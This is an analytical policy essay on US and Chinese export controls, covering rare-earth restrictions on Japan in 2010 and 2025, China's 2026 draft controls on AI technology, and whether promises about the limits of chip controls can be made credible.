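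Chinese officials never announced a restriction on rare earth exports. Premier Wen Jiabao said on 8 October that China "has not and will not obstruct" the trade, and the commerce minister suggested that Chinese companies might be holding back shipments out of patriotism. That month Japan's trade ministry surveyed 152 companies. Of the 66 that replied, 31 traded in rare earths, and all 31 reported trouble (Vekasi 2018, *Politics, markets, and rare commodities*). Some could not get export licences, and others had shipments stopped at customs.

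On 28 September, Japanese minister Banri Kaieda spoke of a "de-facto export prohibition". Japanese officials later told researchers that they had believed the order came from the central government and had treated the halt as a sanction. At the time, though, some played it down by describing shipping delays as common, the French think tank Ifri reported.

China had also cut its 2010 export quota by about 40 percent months before the collision, which offered an innocent explanation for some of the shortage. Vekasi lists three possible aims for the quotas: protecting the environment, drawing manufacturers to China, and gaining leverage over other governments. The World Trade Organization rejected the environmental defence in 2014.

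It seems more likely than not that China deliberately halted metal exports to Japan, though Wang and colleagues think officials improvised the halt. Traders said that Chinese producers with plenty of quota left had stopped exporting. Sceptics argue that there was no embargo because Japan's monthly import figures show no clear drop, but Wang and colleagues reply that those totals combine cheap and scarce metals and could hide a stoppage of a few weeks. The disruption lasted about two months, but companies and governments did not know at the time when it would end.

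### How Japan reduced its dependence, and how some of it returned

On 1 October, ten days after the halt began, Japan's trade ministry invited proposals for reducing reliance on Chinese supply. It subsidized 160 projects with about 42 billion yen ($513 million). Most aimed to use less of the metals, replace them or recycle them, and only seven sought new sources. The whole package cost a little over $1 billion, according to The New York Times' *How Japan built a rare-earth supply chain without China*. In 2011 a state agency, JOGMEC, and the trading company Sojitz invested in the Australian miner Lynas.

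Vekasi used the 2010 halt in Chinese rare earth shipments to test whether political fears affected purchases separately from prices and quotas. Japan and the United States both relied on China for more than 90 percent of their rare earths, but only Japan was in a dispute with Beijing. For each month from 2005 to 2014, Vekasi measured how widely each country spread its purchases. With prices and quotas held constant, the halt's estimated effect on that spread was about eleven times as large in Japan as in the United States, where it was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

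The different responses of two similarly dependent countries are some of the best evidence that beliefs about a restrictor's intent change what a target does. But Japan bought more than half of China's rare-earth exports, so its industry had more to lose. Japan was also the country whose shipments had stopped, so its fears about China's intent are hard to separate from its experience of the stoppage. Some of its hedging also began before the collision. Sumitomo, a Japanese trading company, had set up a rare-earth venture in Kazakhstan three months earlier, in June 2010.

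According to Vekasi, China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from over 90 percent before the halt to around 60 percent in early 2018. Solís and Tagami, in *What lessons can be learned from Japan’s critical minerals strategy?*, give figures of 85 percent in 2009 and 58 percent in 2020. The actual fall was probably smaller, because many of the metals Japan bought from Vietnam came from Chinese mines.

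The share then rose again, to about 70 percent in 2024, according to JOGMEC figures in a newspaper article reprinted by Magzter, and to about 76 percent in January 2026, according to *Japan leans more on China for rare earths despite lower imports* (2026). Japan's dependence on China for some of the rarer metals hardly eased, since few places outside China refine them.

Scholars disagree about how China's rare earth embargo on Japan affected each side. *Market Structure and Economic Sanctions* treats it as a case where sanctions should have been most likely to work, and finds that buyers and sellers adjusted in ways that kept Japan's losses small. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* goes further, arguing that China's restrictions led foreign manufacturers to develop new technology, perhaps enough to leave them better off. Yet Japanese carmakers ran short again when China imposed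 new restrictions on rare earths in April 2025.

### The rare-earth controls of 2025

In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets work at high temperatures. The commerce ministry cited national security and China's obligations to prevent weapons proliferation, and applied the rule to every country. American commentators mostly saw the rule as retaliation for the tariffs.

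The controls of 9 October 2025 went much further, adding five more rare earths, processing technology, and some battery and diamond materials. Beijing also claimed authority over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, as the United States does over chips made with American technology. The law firm GvW (2025) notes that a product could fall under the rule if Chinese materials made up as little as 0.1 percent of its value.

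The announcement came ten days after Washington extended the Entity List to companies half-owned by listed firms. China's commerce ministry said the measures were not bans and it would approve civilian applications that met its rules. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, called them a "global supply-chain power grab", and Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. Europe had done little to provoke the measures, but Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, proposed buying and stockpiling critical minerals jointly.

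The events that followed fit a goal of leverage better than one of lasting denial. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended the October measures for a year, and Washington suspended its rule on half-owned companies. In November 2026 both governments extended their suspensions to 10 January 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) describes the Chinese extension as part of negotiations over a lasting trade deal.

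Other Chinese controls have different prospects:

- The April 2025 licensing of seven rare earths remains in force, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out.
- China has suspended its 2024 ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and weapons makers use, until 27 January 2027.
- A ban on sales of goods with military uses to American military users has stayed in place throughout, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

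An American manufacturer could reasonably read the suspended measures as leverage and the military ban as lasting denial. The April licences are harder to read, because officials can grant them generously or strictly without changing the rule. In the six months after the truce, China exported more rare-earth magnets than in any of the previous four years, but Evenett (2026) found in *Divide and Rule?* that some trading partners did much better than others. Generous sales could also be meant to keep customers dependent, as Chinese officials suspected of the H20.

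Few buyers saw the truce as a reason to relax. The law firm Clark Hill, in *China Hits “Pause” on Rare-Earth Export Controls*, advised companies to use the suspension to review their suppliers, because the controls would probably return. The Pentagon had already agreed to take a stake in the American miner MP Materials. Caixin Global (2026) reported that in March 2026 Japan secured 75 percent of Lynas's output of heavy rare earths, the scarcer group that includes dysprosium, and guaranteed the company a minimum price for its other main product. According to the Lowy Institute, the US government also announced that it would invest more than $500 million in the Brazilian state of Goiás, where a Japanese project aims to build both mines and processing capacity.

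Beijing has been more open with Japan than it was in 2010, both acknowledging its restrictions and giving a reason for them. In January 2026 it banned exports to Japan of goods that could strengthen the Japanese military. The next month the commerce ministry, MOFCOM (2026), barred exporters from supplying such goods to 20 Japanese organizations. When it published further lists in June, MOFCOM (2026) said the earlier ones were meant to curb Japan's "remilitarization". But Tagami, a Japanese researcher, thinks the wording still allows arbitrary enforcement, so a civilian manufacturer cannot be sure of its supplies.

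### The draft controls on AI technology

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of their list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with permission. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Officials can use the list to block a deal. In August 2020, when Trump was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell its video app TikTok, they added to it algorithms that select what users see.

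The new draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents for national defence and critical infrastructure. It could restrict exports of models with 2 trillion or more parameters (the numbers that a developer adjusts in training) or with certain world-leading abilities. *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) names Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as models above that size. The draft also lists some designs for AI processors and memory chips.

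The draft's exemptions are broad. Foreigners could still use a controlled model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Open-source exports and Chinese companies that run their own computing centres abroad would get simpler licensing, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

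The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse, including by systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own, and to keep AI under human control. It also said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) also lists protecting core technologies as an official aim. A government worried only about misuse would have little reason to restrict harmless models, whereas one protecting its lead would restrict any model that foreign rivals could learn from. The 2-trillion threshold fits either aim. Like the US chip thresholds, it has no schedule for increases, and developers could design models to fall just below it.

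Exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft came out. Public comments closed on 15 November, and the ministries had not published a final list by early December. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that an account affiliated with Chinese state television said on 22 October that the AI developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing. These quick registrations suggest that officials did not want the interim requirement to stop exports, although both companies are prominent and may have received special treatment.

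Chinese accounts call the draft routine. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) says it targets no particular country. Foreign analysts and lawyers, who have commented more than their governments have, are divided:

- **Retaliation to come:** Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, thinks the draft exposes how fragile the truce is and that Washington may soon answer with restrictions of its own.
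- **A reply to Western rules:** Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia sees a response to Western governments' demands for control over AI, telecoms and other key technologies.
- **Mostly a compliance matter:** Leonhard Xu of the Berlin consultancy Sinolytics stresses that a control is usually not a ban, but that the registration duty applies at once, even to exports already under way. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) quotes both Cutler and Xu.

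The draft also takes the opposite approach to remote access from the American rule of November 2026, which limits how much computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad. Beijing would let foreigners use its best models online and restrict only copies that they could run on their own servers. China would keep the revenue and the ability to cut off users' access. A government would choose this arrangement if it wanted foreign customers to depend on it, but also if it only wanted to stop competitors from copying its work.

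Foreign users of Chinese models also have less to fear than buyers of Chinese minerals. Most could switch quickly to an American model, usually at a higher price, so a cutoff would give Beijing little leverage. Reuters reported in July that Chinese authorities had discussed limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. A foreign company that builds its products on Chinese AI has some reason to doubt that the exemption for online access will last, but it risks little by waiting to see.

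### Why substitution differs for minerals and chips

Targets of American and Chinese controls have responded in similar ways. They stockpiled, subsidized new suppliers, bargained, and kept hedging after the restricting country eased its controls. Their responses differed mostly because the restricted goods differed.

| | Advanced chips | Rare earths |
|---|---|---|
| Is a fixed lag possible? | Yes, because newer chips keep appearing | No, because the metals do not improve |
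| Does a stockpile keep its value? | No, it falls behind the frontier | Yes |
| What happens after a cutoff? | Chips already installed keep working | Factories stop when stocks run out |
| What makes substitution slow? | Mastering the technology | Refining costs, and the risk that China cuts prices |

A buyer of rare earths only has to consider whether China intends a restriction as leverage, a temporary delay or permanent denial, not whether it wants a fixed lag. Stockpiling is a better response for rare earths than for chips, partly because the quantities are small. Japan imported only about 1,500 tons from all countries in January 2026. But magnet factories need a constant supply of metal, so a cutoff can hurt them within weeks or months.

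Neither kind of substitution is quick. According to Gizmodo's *How China's Rare Earth Weapon Went From Boom to Bust*, GAO estimated in April 2010, five months before the halt, that rebuilding an American rare-earth supply chain could take up to 15 years. Some steps take much less time. Two years after the halt, Ifri and CIGS (2012) noted that glassmakers had replaced cerium with zirconium in polishing powders. Magnet makers also learned to use less dysprosium by concentrating it on the surface. Chinese chip companies have found partial solutions too, such as using software more efficiently, but their substitutes have to catch up with chips that keep improving.

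Even partial substitution greatly weakens a dominant supplier's threats. In the formula by Clayton, Coppola and colleagues, the threat a supplier can make rises with −ln(1 − ω), where ω is its market share. If we treat China's share of Japan's rare earth imports as ω, the term falls from 2.30 at 90 percent to 0.87 at 58 percent, then rises to 1.43 at 76 percent. By this rough measure, Japan had lost more than a third of its gain by early 2026 but was still much safer than in 2010. The calculation overstates Japan's safety because it should be done separately for each metal, and China's share of the heavy rare earths is much higher.

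Japan's recovery may have faded because its companies could go back to buying from China once rare earths were cheap and available again. Beijing prevented a similar return to foreign chips by discouraging companies from buying the H20 and limiting imports of the H200. The two governments also had different reasons to persist, since China has faced repeated new restrictions since 2018, whereas Japan had years of fairly normal trade after 2010.

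Tagami argues that new refineries outside China will need governments to guarantee purchases of their whole output for a fixed period, because Chinese producers could otherwise increase supply and drive the refineries out of business. A short guarantee makes sense only if the government expects China's controls to end.

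## Whether a stated goal would be believed

If Washington announced that Chinese companies could always buy the chips that American companies were buying two years earlier, Chinese planners would know the goal but would still have to judge whether Washington would stick to it. Research on coercion (using threats to change another state's behavior) suggests that powerful countries find it especially hard to make such promises believable.

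### The assurance dilemma

A threat gives someone a reason to obey only if obeying will spare them. In *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, Pauly (2024) describes an "assurance dilemma," in which the steps a state takes to make its threat more credible also make its promise to hold back less credible. A government that passes harsh sanctions laws and calls its adversary untrustworthy looks more likely to punish, but also more likely to keep punishing after the adversary gives in.

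Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, gives three reasons why a target may expect punishment whatever it does. Each has a parallel in the chip controls:

- The same punishment may back several demands. South Africa's apartheid government expected no relief for giving up its nuclear programme, because it also faced sanctions over apartheid. Chinese officials likewise hear about weapons, surveillance and trade.
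- Several parties may be able to punish. A deal with the White House does not bind Congress.
- A concession may reveal something that invites new demands. If China let inspectors see where its AI chips were, it would also show Washington what to restrict next.

Pauly's remedies are to separate the demands, control anyone who could spoil the deal, and show the target that the coercer already knows what a concession would reveal.

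The main test case is Iran, which in 2015 accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Pauly argues that American threats had been credible for years, and that the promise of relief became more credible. The Obama administration negotiated only over the nuclear programme, leaving out missiles and foreign policy. It agreed to disentangle sanctions that earlier administrations had imposed for overlapping reasons, and it shaped a law that limited how far Congress could interfere with the relief. Iran began negotiating only after the danger of an Israeli attack had receded, which is odd if threats were what persuaded it.

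Others credit the election of new leaders in both countries and the economic rewards in the deal. Iran had also cut back its weapons work in 2003, after the United States invaded Iraq, without any promise in return, though Pauly notes that it complied only in part. The promise lasted only until 2018, when President Trump withdrew from the agreement while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to it. A Chinese planner could learn from this case that American assurances can be made believable, but that the next president can break them.

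### What greater power does to a promise

*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) tested part of this argument with a survey of 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Respondents imagined advising the US government in 2025, when China demanded that Washington recognize its claim to the Diaoyu Islands. The survey randomly varied which country had military superiority in the region and whether China had kept to an earlier deal with Vietnam over other islands or had made further demands.

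Chinese superiority raised respondents' belief in China's threat by about 0.40 points on a five-point scale and lowered their belief that China would leave American forces alone after a concession by about 0.18 points. A record of restraint raised their belief that China would leave those forces alone by about 0.34 points and made them about 13 percent less willing to resist, but it had no detectable effect on their belief in the threat.

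In the survey by Cebul and colleagues, greater power made China's promises less believable, but it strengthened China's threat more, so respondents were less willing to resist overall. They note that the typical respondent began unsure whether China would carry out its threat, so greater power could still make the threat more believable. If a target already believes the threat, extra power might mostly damage the promise. That seems closer to China's position, since few people in Beijing have doubted since 2018 that Washington can cut off a company. But the respondents were members of the American public, the dispute was over territory, and China's record was a single episode, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to Chinese officials responding to chip restrictions.

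### A restriction that asks for nothing

Coercion includes a demand on the target, but a policy of denial may not. Pauly argues that a threat without a demand carries no assurance, because nothing the target does can affect the outcome. In 2003, a senior American official replied "Take a number" when a reporter asked what Iran should learn from the invasion of Iraq.

Permanent denial works the same way. If the United States wants to keep China below a certain level of computing power whatever it does, China can do nothing to end the restriction, and the United States is making no promise that China could doubt. Pauly's account of Iraq in the 1990s suggests how a target behaves in that position. Iraq destroyed its banned weapons programmes but came to believe that no amount of compliance would lift the sanctions. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could "have sanctions with inspectors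 or sanctions without inspectors", and he chose to do without the inspectors. A country that sees no way to end a chip restriction has just as little reason to refrain from smuggling.

The assurance dilemma does apply to restrictions used as leverage, where a concession is supposed to restore access. It applied to ZTE, which could meet the terms for lifting its ban.

A fixed lag falls between the two. The restrictor asks for nothing, but it promises to limit how far it holds the target back. The survey's finding about power probably carries over, because a restrictor that is pulling ahead has less to lose by breaking its promise. The value of a good record probably carries over too. Washington could build such a record by raising the cap on schedule for several years, but the target has to decide about its factories before those years are up.

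A government can also clarify the goal of its restrictions for its own side without reassuring the target. CNAS's *Why the United States Needs Economic Coercion Doctrine* (2026) says that American economic measures often have ambiguous objectives and no clear criteria for ending them, citing the sanctions on Russia after 2014 as an example. It recommends treating the chip controls as a way to shape the long-term environment and deter China, rather than to make China change course quickly. That would help American agencies and allies plan. But a policy of long-term shaping has no obvious end, so Chinese readers could reasonably take it as confirmation that the United States means to deny China the chips permanently.

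### How firmly a target has to believe

Pauly stresses that assurances do not have to be perfectly credible, since every concession is partly a bet. In the earlier investment example, a domestic programme cost 25 and saved 48 under permanent denial, 19.2 under a fixed lag and nothing under a three-year delay. Suppose the restrictor promises one of the milder policies, and the target assumes that a broken promise would mean permanent denial. If the target compares expected savings with cost, it will forgo the programme when it thinks the chance of the promise being kept is above about 80% for a fixed lag, or about 48% for a three-year delay.

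| Promise | Saving from the programme if the promise holds | Saving if it fails | Belief needed for the target not to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access returns after three years | 0 | 48 | 48 percent |
| Fixed lag | 19.2 | 48 | 80 percent |

A promised lag has to be far more believable than a promised end date, because the target still loses something under a lag even if the restrictor keeps its promise. If each presidential election brought a 30 percent chance that the new government would drop the promise, the promise would have a 49 percent chance of surviving two elections. That is just enough for an end date but much too low for a lag.

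The figures are invented, and they overstate the harm from a promise that officials break only after the target has had some years of access. The confidence required also depends on how much denial harms the target. If that harm were three times as large each year, the target would need to be about 83 percent sure of the end date before deciding not to build.

### Five ways to make a limit credible

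American officials could take several steps to make a limited goal harder to abandon. Each has drawbacks, and a later government could undo any of them.

| Device | What it costs the restrictor | How a later government could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Its bargaining power fades as the date approaches | Issue a new rule, or win a vote if the date is in a statute |
| Threshold tied by formula to the frontier | It must sell chips whose dangers it cannot yet judge | Lengthen the lag or redefine the frontier |
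| Published conditions for removal | It must lift controls on a country that is still a rival | Add conditions, or declare that the target has broken them |
| Commitments shared with allies | Allies gain a say over any tightening | Act alone under the foreign direct product rule |
| Verified limits on military use | It pays for inspections, and civilian buyers get the chips | Declare the inspections inadequate |

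In practice the two governments have set end dates for relief more readily than for restrictions. Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China* lists several restrictions that Washington suspended only until late 2026, including some tariffs and the rule on half-owned companies. Such restrictions would return if officials did nothing, which gives buyers a reason to stockpile, whereas a control with an expiry date would give them a reason to wait.

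Washington and Beijing published different versions of one promise in the same deal. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) said that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths and other critical minerals. Beijing suspended its October controls for a year and kept the licensing it had introduced in April.

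A formula for raising the cap on chip exports would be the easiest promise to check. Nvidia introduced its Blackwell chips in late 2024, so a formula with a two-year lag would let Chinese companies buy them around the end of 2026. American officials still presume they will deny licenses to export those chips to China. If the cap rose automatically on the promised date, Chinese planners would have stronger evidence of the American goal than any speech could give them.

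But a formula might be tied to the wrong measure. Chatham House argues that AI developers increasingly make progress through better algorithms and model designs, and that hardware alone no longer determines who is ahead. A two-year gap in chips might therefore mean a much smaller gap in AI, and American officials would then want to break the promise. AI might also become dangerous at a particular level of computing power, which a rising cap would eventually pass.

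Published conditions would work best if each control had its own, following Pauly's advice to separate demands. Officials could say, for example, that inspections would restore access to one class of chip regardless of disputes over fentanyl or tariffs. They would then have to keep that commitment even in a year when relations were bad.

Allies could witness a promise, and their chipmaking companies would have a commercial reason to object if Washington broke it. Chatham House says that America's partners need a consistent position from Washington so they can plan. But an ally that kept its controls after the United States had lifted its own would become one of the spoilers Pauly describes.

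The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorized locations. These checks could show that a chip was still in a civilian data centre, but the Chinese army could still use a model that a civilian company had trained there. Chinese regulators, who have already investigated the H20 for back doors, would also be suspicious of a chip that reported its location.

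These devices can make a reversal slow and public, but they cannot bind a future Congress. A few months' warning would give the target time to fill its warehouses, though not to build a chip factory, so it would have less need to keep a large stockpile all the time.

### The case for staying vague

A restrictor can have good reasons not to commit to a stated goal, the most obvious being to preserve its bargaining power. Once officials have promised to seek only a two-year lag, Chinese negotiators will treat everything that limit allows as already theirs and will offer nothing for it. If the limit is unstated, the restrictor can bargain over each relaxation separately, as Washington tried to do with the H20 chip.

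Vagueness also keeps Congress, toolmakers and allies behind the same rule even though they want different things from it. If the restricting government stated a precise goal, it might lose the allied help that makes the controls work. A restriction with a clear purpose could be less useful than a vague one if it is easier to evade.

In 2022 officials did not know which chips would matter most for running models, or how much software would improve the performance of weak chips. Any schedule they had published then would probably have needed rewriting within a year, and a government that breaks a specific promise may end up less trusted than one that never made it.

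Finally, a stated end date helps the target plan. The target can buy just enough chips to last until then and avoid spending money on factories that would open too late. A restrictor that privately wants permanent denial gains even more from silence, as the investment example showed. Openness can also backfire when the goal is unwelcome, as Howard Lutnick's remark about addiction did.

These arguments are strong, but the first is weaker than it looks, because a state that restricts technology to win a concession still has to say which concession it wants. Officials may also worry that promising a limit would make them look weak. The survey by Cebul and colleagues offers some evidence against this, since it found that a record of restraint did not make China's threats less believable.

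The main risk of vagueness is that the target may plan for permanent denial when the restricting country wanted something milder. How much this matters depends on what the target has already decided. China has been paying for a domestic chip industry for years, and a clear American promise now would probably stop few projects. Vagueness does more harm with a target that is still deciding, such as one of the middle-tier countries under the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, or with a technology that nobody has restricted before.

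### The talks on AI in 2026

Trump and Xi had several chances in 2026 to say what the chip controls were for. They discussed guardrails for AI in Beijing in May but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Before the next round, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Axios that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" and how to avoid "bifurcation of our two systems" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Scoop*). Chip controls encourage such a split by giving Chinese developers a reason to build on Chinese hardware, but Bessent's statement did not mention the controls.

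After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House said the dialogue was meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits". Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had defined which incidents would count. The White House also said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese State Council's version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it AI throughout.

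Both sides were wary of what the talks could become. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television had warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China.

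Thorbecke argues that talks on AI safety should be kept separate from the economic contest, so that neither side can use the worst risks as leverage. But the first US-China dialogue on AI took place during trade negotiations, in the same round as talks on tariffs, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Separating the subjects would protect the safety talks but take chip controls off the agenda. Keeping them together would let negotiators discuss the controls, but it would also give Chinese officials more reason to think they could get the controls lifted in exchange for concessions.

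The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced the remote-access rule. According to the state news agency Xinhua, Trump called for more cooperation in areas such as farm products, energy and super intelligence, and Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Xinhua's account does not mention this agreement, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how it would work.

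The terms of the September dialogue do not cover the purpose or duration of the chip controls, and Xinhua's account of the November meeting does not mention export controls. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen for the summit, said in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) that farm trade was much easier to advance than chip controls, so the two sides might start with farm trade to build trust.

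The talks could still matter later if an agreement on military AI became the basis for a verified limit on military use. That would require American officials to say that they would ease the controls in return, which no one has offered. Trump's assurances in Shenzhen were personal. He told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". A chip factory takes years to build and lasts for many more, so Chinese planners have to think about Trump's successors. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, a few weeks before the trade truce runs out on 10 January.
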